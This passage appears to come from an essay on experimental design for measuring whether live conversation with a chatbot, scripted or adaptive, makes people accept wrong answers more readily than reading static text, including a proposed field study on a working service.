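Prewritten answers keep the content constant, but they may remove what makes live chats persuasive. If a user objects that the rice sat beside a hot oven, a real chatbot can explain why that doesn't matter, while a script can only repeat its general reassurance. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes clarification and reciprocal exchange as possible in live dialogue with AI but not with static material. So even if a scripted experiment finds that taking part in the conversation has no effect, it might still have one with an adaptive chatbot.

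Yazan and colleagues compromised by fixing the first answer, then letting OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reply freely and search the web. The conversation was realistic, but the chatbot might have corrected users who questioned a false answer, which would have made the misinformation weaker for some users than for others.

Researchers could also add a second live group, in which a language model must defend the assigned answer, true or false, but can respond to whatever the user says, using only reasons from an approved list. These conversations would get yoked readers too. If live users accepted 2 percentage points more errors than their readers with the scripted chatbot and 6 points more with the adaptive one, the extra 4 points would show how much more persuasive replies are when they address the user's own doubts. The readers see replies to someone else's doubts, which is a flaw in a test of participation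 alone but is the difference this comparison is meant to test.

The adaptive model would sometimes fail to defend the false answer, or would invent a reason that isn't on the list. Removing those conversations would repeat the mistake with exclusions, so researchers have to keep them in the analysis. They can count the claims in each transcript to see how far the content drifted.

Even an adaptive chatbot can't make people care about a question that a researcher gave them. Researchers would need people who are asking for their own reasons, but they can't ethically plant errors in the answers to real medical questions. They could, however, randomise whether a working service displays the answers it already gives as a chat or as a page of text, and have experts check them afterwards. The errors would be natural, and users could receive the experts' corrections. Such a study would have to be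 very large. If 5% of answers were wrong, collecting the 3,060 errors needed to detect a 5-point effect would take about 61,000 answers. An operator with millions of users could gather that many quickly, but a university laboratory would do better to start with the scripted version.
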